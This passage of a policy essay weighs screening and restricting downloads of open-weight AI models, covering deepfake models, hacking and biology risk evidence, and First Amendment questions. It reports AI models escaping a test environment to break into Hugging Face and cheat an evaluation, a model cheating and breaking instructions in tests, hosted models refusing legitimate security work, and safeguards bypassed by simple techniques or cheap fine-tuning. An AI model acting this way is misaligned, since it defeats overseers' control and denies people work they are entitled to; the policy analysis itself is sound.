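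The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, makes the obvious objection that only legitimate American companies and researchers would obey a ban, while bad actors abroad would download the weights anyway. MacCarthy answers that gun laws make the public safer even though they don't disarm every criminal. He argues that a banned model would move to the parts of the internet where people trade stolen credit cards, and that most businesses would avoid it. He regards offshore hosts as the real difficulty and wants the United States to seek China's cooperation.

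His argument holds up best for very large models. At 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 needs about 1,400 GB of memory, more than two servers with eight H100 chips each have. Almost everyone who wants to use it must rent hardware or go to a hosting company, and a ban would bind the American providers. But Feng reports that computing systems from Alibaba and Huawei can already run K3, so a refused customer could turn to a Chinese provider. The argument is weaker for a deepfake adapter that runs on a gaming computer, because its user needs no host after the download.

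The draft executive order on Chinese models would have done less about misuse. It would have made hosts responsible for a model's security, such as when a hidden flaw let an intruder into a customer's system. A host could have met that duty without asking customers who they were or what they were doing.

### Payment companies and Civitai

Payment companies can force a site to change without a court order, because a site that sells anything needs a way to collect the money. In 2025, their pressure led Civitai to ban models that imitate real people. The ban covered most of the nearly 35,000 deepfake variants Hawkins had counted.

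Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. If these came from the same collection that Hawkins counted, roughly one in seven reappeared there. Others may have gone to smaller sites or stayed on their makers' computers. The one-in-seven figure may also understate the remaining harm, since users probably saved the popular models first. Still, a model missing from both of the best-known sites is harder for a casual user to find.

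Payment companies have less influence over Hugging Face, where downloads are free. They could threaten its paid services, such as rented computing, but that would punish paying customers for what non-paying users do. Sites that accept cryptocurrency can avoid card companies altogether.

Payment companies also decide privately what to refuse, and a site or its users may have no way to appeal. A card company that wants to protect its reputation has little reason to distinguish between a fake nude of a real woman and legal erotic art of an invented one. The legal duty that Shultz and colleagues propose could at least define what payment companies must refuse.

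### Firms, named users and strangers

| Measure | Whom it binds | Record by early December 2026 | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | People who accepted it, and perhaps everyone who copies the file | Reported military use in China despite Meta's ban | Anyone the developer can't find or sue |
| EU nudification ban | Providers and professional users in the EU | Nine of ten leading sites online on the first day | Offshore sites for now, and probably private users |
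| British possession offence | Anyone in the UK who has a banned generator | Too new to judge | People the police have no reason to suspect |
| EU duties on hosts | Companies that store others' material, with stricter rules for the largest | Investigations of X and questions to Apple, Google and Meta | Small offshore hosts and torrents |
| US action on Chinese models | Federal agencies and their suppliers, if Congress passes the bills | No ban on downloads | Private companies and individuals |
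| Payment pressure | Sites that take cards | Civitai's ban on models of real people | Free downloads and cryptocurrency |

Most of these measures work on companies that want to stay in business. An anonymous person who runs a model at home has no contract to lose and no payment account linked to the model. Police can usually find that person only by investigating harm they have caused.

Identifying the offender is easier for some harms than for others. A girl who finds a fake nude of herself may be able to tell police who had the original photograph, and a search of one phone might settle the matter without records from Hugging Face. A company hit by ransomware may know nothing about the attacker, who could be in another country, so investigators would need a record that connects a name to a rented server, an account or a download.

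## What are the arguments for and against screening downloads?

Supporters of screening want it to produce a list of names that investigators could consult after an attack. They also expect it to discourage casual misuse and slow the spread of a dangerous file while defenders prepare. Opponents think it would stop few determined people and burden everyone else. Much of the American debate is about banning or licensing open-weight models, which would go further than checking the people who download them, so some arguments on both sides apply only partly to screening.

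### What a gate could achieve

Screening mostly deters people who aren't very committed. Someone who has to show a passport to get a hacking model may give up, even if a copy exists elsewhere. Alan Woodward's concern about offering everyone models with their safeguards removed rests on the same point.

A record of downloads matters more for rare, specialised files. If an attack required a particular biological model that 300 people had downloaded, police would have 300 names to start from, and the people on the list would know they could be traced. Jassi Pannu makes this kind of argument in objecting to hazardous virus data being posted where nobody can track the downloads. The list would lose most of its value once one of the 300 shared the file.

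Anthropic argues that restricting access to a model gives defenders time to prepare. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave it only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. Z.ai also gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and published the weights later.

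Both companies restricted access before release, while they held the only copies. Britain's AI Security Institute, AISI, has estimated how long such a head start lasts. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as an Anthropic model from February on narrow hacking tasks, and matched one from the previous November on longer tasks. That put it four to seven months behind the best hosted models, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Screening downloads would probably give a shorter head start, because a single leak would end it, and LLaMA leaked within a week.

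Early access helps defenders find flaws, but they also have to get fixes to users quickly, because a published fix can show attackers where to look before users receive it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI with the "patch gap", the period between a software maker publishing a fix and users receiving it. The AI model GLM-5.3 used fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser to work out how to attack the flaws they repaired. It succeeded against six releases for roughly $1,000 each, according to *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026).

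### What honest users would pay

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, gives an example of how restrictions can hinder defenders. According to *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026), two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on their evaluation. Hugging Face's staff wanted to analyse more than 17,000 logged events, but commercial American models refused because the logs contained live attack code, so the staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Delangue told CBS that the company had defended itself with an open model.

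Other security teams have met the same refusals. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused to help its author's team check the team's own software.

Delangue's company, Hugging Face, makes money from open models, but his example is still a good one. It supports having open-weight models available, but it is only indirectly an argument against screening, because the refusals came from safeguards on hosted models. Screening might have let Hugging Face's security staff download a model if they already had approval, but an approval that takes three days is useless during a break-in. Any screening system for security tools would therefore need to approve organisations in advance, and it would fail those that hadn't expected to need access.

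The same break-in illustrates the privacy objection. If Hugging Face had kept passport scans of its users, the intruders might have reached those too. Discord, a chat service, said in October 2025 that hackers had obtained images of identity documents from about 70,000 users through a company that handled its customer support. A hub could reduce this risk by hiring a specialist to check documents and keeping only the results, but investigators would depend on the specialist's records. Deleting all records would protect users best, but the hub would have nothing to give the police.

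Small developers would find screening hardest to afford. The Commerce Department estimated that checking a cloud customer would take 20 minutes. At that rate, one employee would need about 20 months to check 10,000 people who asked for a student's model. Meta could pay for that, but the student couldn't. The hub could do the checks instead, but it would have to recover the cost from someone. Small users also value open models. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) to the US government states that open models have significant advantages for non-profit organisations like the institute.

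Some opponents see restrictions as a way for large companies to hold back competitors. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, published by DeepLearning.AI, accuses the makers of proprietary models of lobbying against open rivals that have almost caught up. In July 2026, when the Trump administration was considering limits on open-weight models, Nvidia organised an open letter against them. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late and Anthropic did not sign, according to *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026). Anthropic sells hosted access and had never released an open-weight model. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and has since agreed to buy Hugging Face. Each company's position suits its business, which is a reason to check its evidence but doesn't show that the position is wrong.

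### Does restriction move the risk?

Restrictions could also make matters worse by pushing people to places that nobody monitors, as Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, bases much of his case on poorer countries. Only 39 countries have public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer the graphics chips that AI needs. Most governments can't train an advanced model, so downloading one is their best way to have a system under their own control. Without that option, a health ministry might have to send patients' records to a foreign company's servers.

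Gomes expects restrictions to increase unofficial use inside organisations, deepen dependence on foreign cloud companies and push users towards providers outside Western rules. His evidence comes mostly from other kinds of restriction. American authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and 69% of organisations in a survey of cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools.

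This evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but not that the restrictions made the world less safe. Showing that would require comparing total misuse with and without them. China might be getting far fewer chips through smuggling than it would have bought legally. The survey covered office workers using public chatbots, which is very different from downloading a pathogen model. Civitai's ban on models of real people is a closer comparison. Perhaps one in seven of those models moved to Hugging Face, which suggests only partial displacement.

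Screening is most likely to push users elsewhere when the models are easy to get from another country. Stan reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the year to August 2026. If Hugging Face required a passport to download them, many users could switch to ModelScope, where an American investigator would have much more trouble getting the records.

Gomes also argues that restricting downloads misses the real weakness: fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. He cites an experiment in which researchers weakened the safeguards of a hosted OpenAI model by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. The point is fair, but a company that hosts the model can at least inspect the training examples.

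Gomes prefers to build controls into chips. The hardware would keep signed records of large training runs, check in periodically with an authority and, as in hardware locking, tie the most capable models to approved machines. Chips already in use would remain outside the rules for years. Gomes also acknowledges that governments could abuse such controls for surveillance or censorship.

His argument is narrower than his title suggests. He accepts that limits on access can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, and he thinks they work better alongside a supervised alternative such as subsidised cloud access. Carter and Butchello's plan for biological tools similarly applies lighter checks to hosted access.

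Some critics of restrictions on hacking tools argue that it is too late for them to work. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking abilities in friendly hands. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, wants the debate to move on from denying attackers access to the best models. Their argument is strong for models that are already public, but it applies less to a future model that is much better at hacking, or to a biological dataset that no one has posted yet.

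### How much harm do downloadable models add?

Whether screening is justified despite these drawbacks depends on how much harm open downloads cause. In 2024 NTIA proposed a "marginal risk" test, which counted a risk only if open-weight models increased it compared with closed models, with other technology such as search engines, and with the open-weight models that people could already download. Under this test, a model that gives alarming answers adds no marginal risk if the same information is in library books.

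For hacking, the best-known evidence is Anthropic's September 2026 test of GLM-5.3. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts at browser exploits (12%), compared with 56 successes for Mythos Preview. That gap could easily be due to chance. A 12% success rate is a concern because attackers can try repeatedly. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once 72% of the time. In practice, the model may be unable to exploit some flaws however often it tries.

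Fasano and colleagues also bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. This is relevant to NTIA's first comparison because a closed model of similar ability would have refused those attackers. However, the Amazon researchers showed in June that Anthropic's safeguards can fail too.

Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 is good at hacking. Anthropic competes with the model's maker, Z.ai, but other testers support the finding. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks, and Epoch AI's Firefox attacks also support the finding. The security firm Irregular recorded successful multistage attacks, although the model also cheated and broke instructions in separate tests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its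 way to correct answers*). The best hosted model was still ahead. Baptista and Chen report that, by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on a test of turning flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5.

None of these tests measures harm. Anthropic gave the model known vulnerabilities, which an up-to-date browser usually protects against. A real attacker also has to reach the victim, avoid detection and make money. Some hackers want to try, and in June they were discussing on Russian-language forums how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Yet by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to that model. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Blanco cites, thinks this weakens the case for a ban.

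A month without reported harm from a model is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but only weak evidence that the model does no harm. Victims rarely learn which tools an attacker used, and a model running on the attacker's own machine sends no logs to anyone. Investigations can also take longer than a month.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than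 any single model.

The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with AI got further through most of the tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

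Because the safety classifiers were off, the trial gives a fair idea of what a novice could have done with a downloaded chatbot of similar ability in the summer of 2025. It provides little evidence about later models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case. It also didn't test the people who matter most for restrictions on biological data. A trained virologist already has the manual skills the novices lacked, and might gain more from a specialised model such as Evo 2 than a beginner gains from a chatbot.

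The evidence of harm is strongest for sexual deepfakes, where researchers have counted the models, the downloads and the requests. For hacking, there is good evidence that models are capable of it but little evidence that they have caused damage. For biology, the one large trial found that models gave beginners at most a modest benefit. A lack of past cases is not very reassuring, though, because even a rare event could be catastrophic.

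### Washington's advice in 2024, and since

NTIA applied its test in July 2024 and advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being, but to collect evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew. It also noted that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after a developer had released the model, when it would be too late to restrict that model.

NTIA's advice no longer guides policy, and neither does the Biden order that asked for it. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, went further than NTIA and encouraged American companies to release open-weight models. Models then improved, and by the time Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, saw the dispute as more about who may build, copy and distribute AI than about what it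 can do.

By October the US government had a new framework for advanced models, which Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls a de facto licensing system. The administration hadn't published the framework, and it was unclear which models it covered. The voluntary safety review that MacCarthy criticised left out open-weight models. The government had therefore become warier of powerful models without adopting any rule about who may download them.

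### Are model weights speech?

A US law requiring screening would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. The amendment restricts the government, so Hugging Face can screen its users voluntarily without raising that issue.

The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the US government required a licence to publish encryption software on the internet. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish a program he had written. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled in his favour. It held that the source code was speech and that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, which American courts almost never allow. The court later withdrew that ruling to rehear the case with more judges, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the decision isn't binding.

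Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for his students. In his case, another appeals court agreed in 2000 that source code deserves First Amendment protection because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It returned the case to a lower court to consider the new rules, without deciding whether the old ones had been lawful. Neither case therefore settled how far the government can restrict code. In 2001 a third appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did.

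Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code. A programmer can read Junger's code and learn how a cipher works, but nobody learns much by reading billions of numbers. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights work mainly as instructions for machines. An essay in Lawfare argues instead that language models have a strong claim to count as "pure speech" because developers make them from human expression. The think tank TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) also relies on the public's right to receive information, which would belong to the person downloading a model as well as to its author.

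Whether model weights count as speech affects what the government must prove to defend a law restricting them. If weights are pure speech, the government would generally need a compelling reason and the least restrictive means of achieving its aim. If a law targets only what weights do, the government needs an important reason, and the law may not burden much more speech than necessary. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* predicts that limits on sharing weights with dangerous abilities would survive a First Amendment challenge, since courts have repeatedly upheld such limits even for source code. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, is more doubtful and sees only a narrow path for federal regulation.

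Screening burdens speech less than a ban does, because people who pass the check still get the file. Two Supreme Court cases suggest how judges might treat it. In 1965 the court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda, since many would be afraid to ask. In 2025 it upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify visitors' ages to keep out children, who have no right to the material. A law that checked adults before they downloaded an ordinary language model would be more like the 1965 law. A law covering only a short list of models shown to be dangerous would be easier to defend.

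Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections without waiting for the courts to settle the question. The Supreme Court required such protections for film censorship in 1965. A censor had to decide quickly, go to court promptly if it wanted to ban a film, and prove there that the ban was justified.

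Rules like these, applied to model weights, would give the government a deadline and require it to show why a particular model was dangerous. That could be difficult within a few weeks, because testing a model thoroughly takes time. Someone whom an official refused permission to download a listed model would get reasons for the refusal and review by a judge. A researcher whom Meta turns down on Hugging Face would get neither, because Meta isn't the government. Congress would have to create a separate legal right to appeal private refusals.
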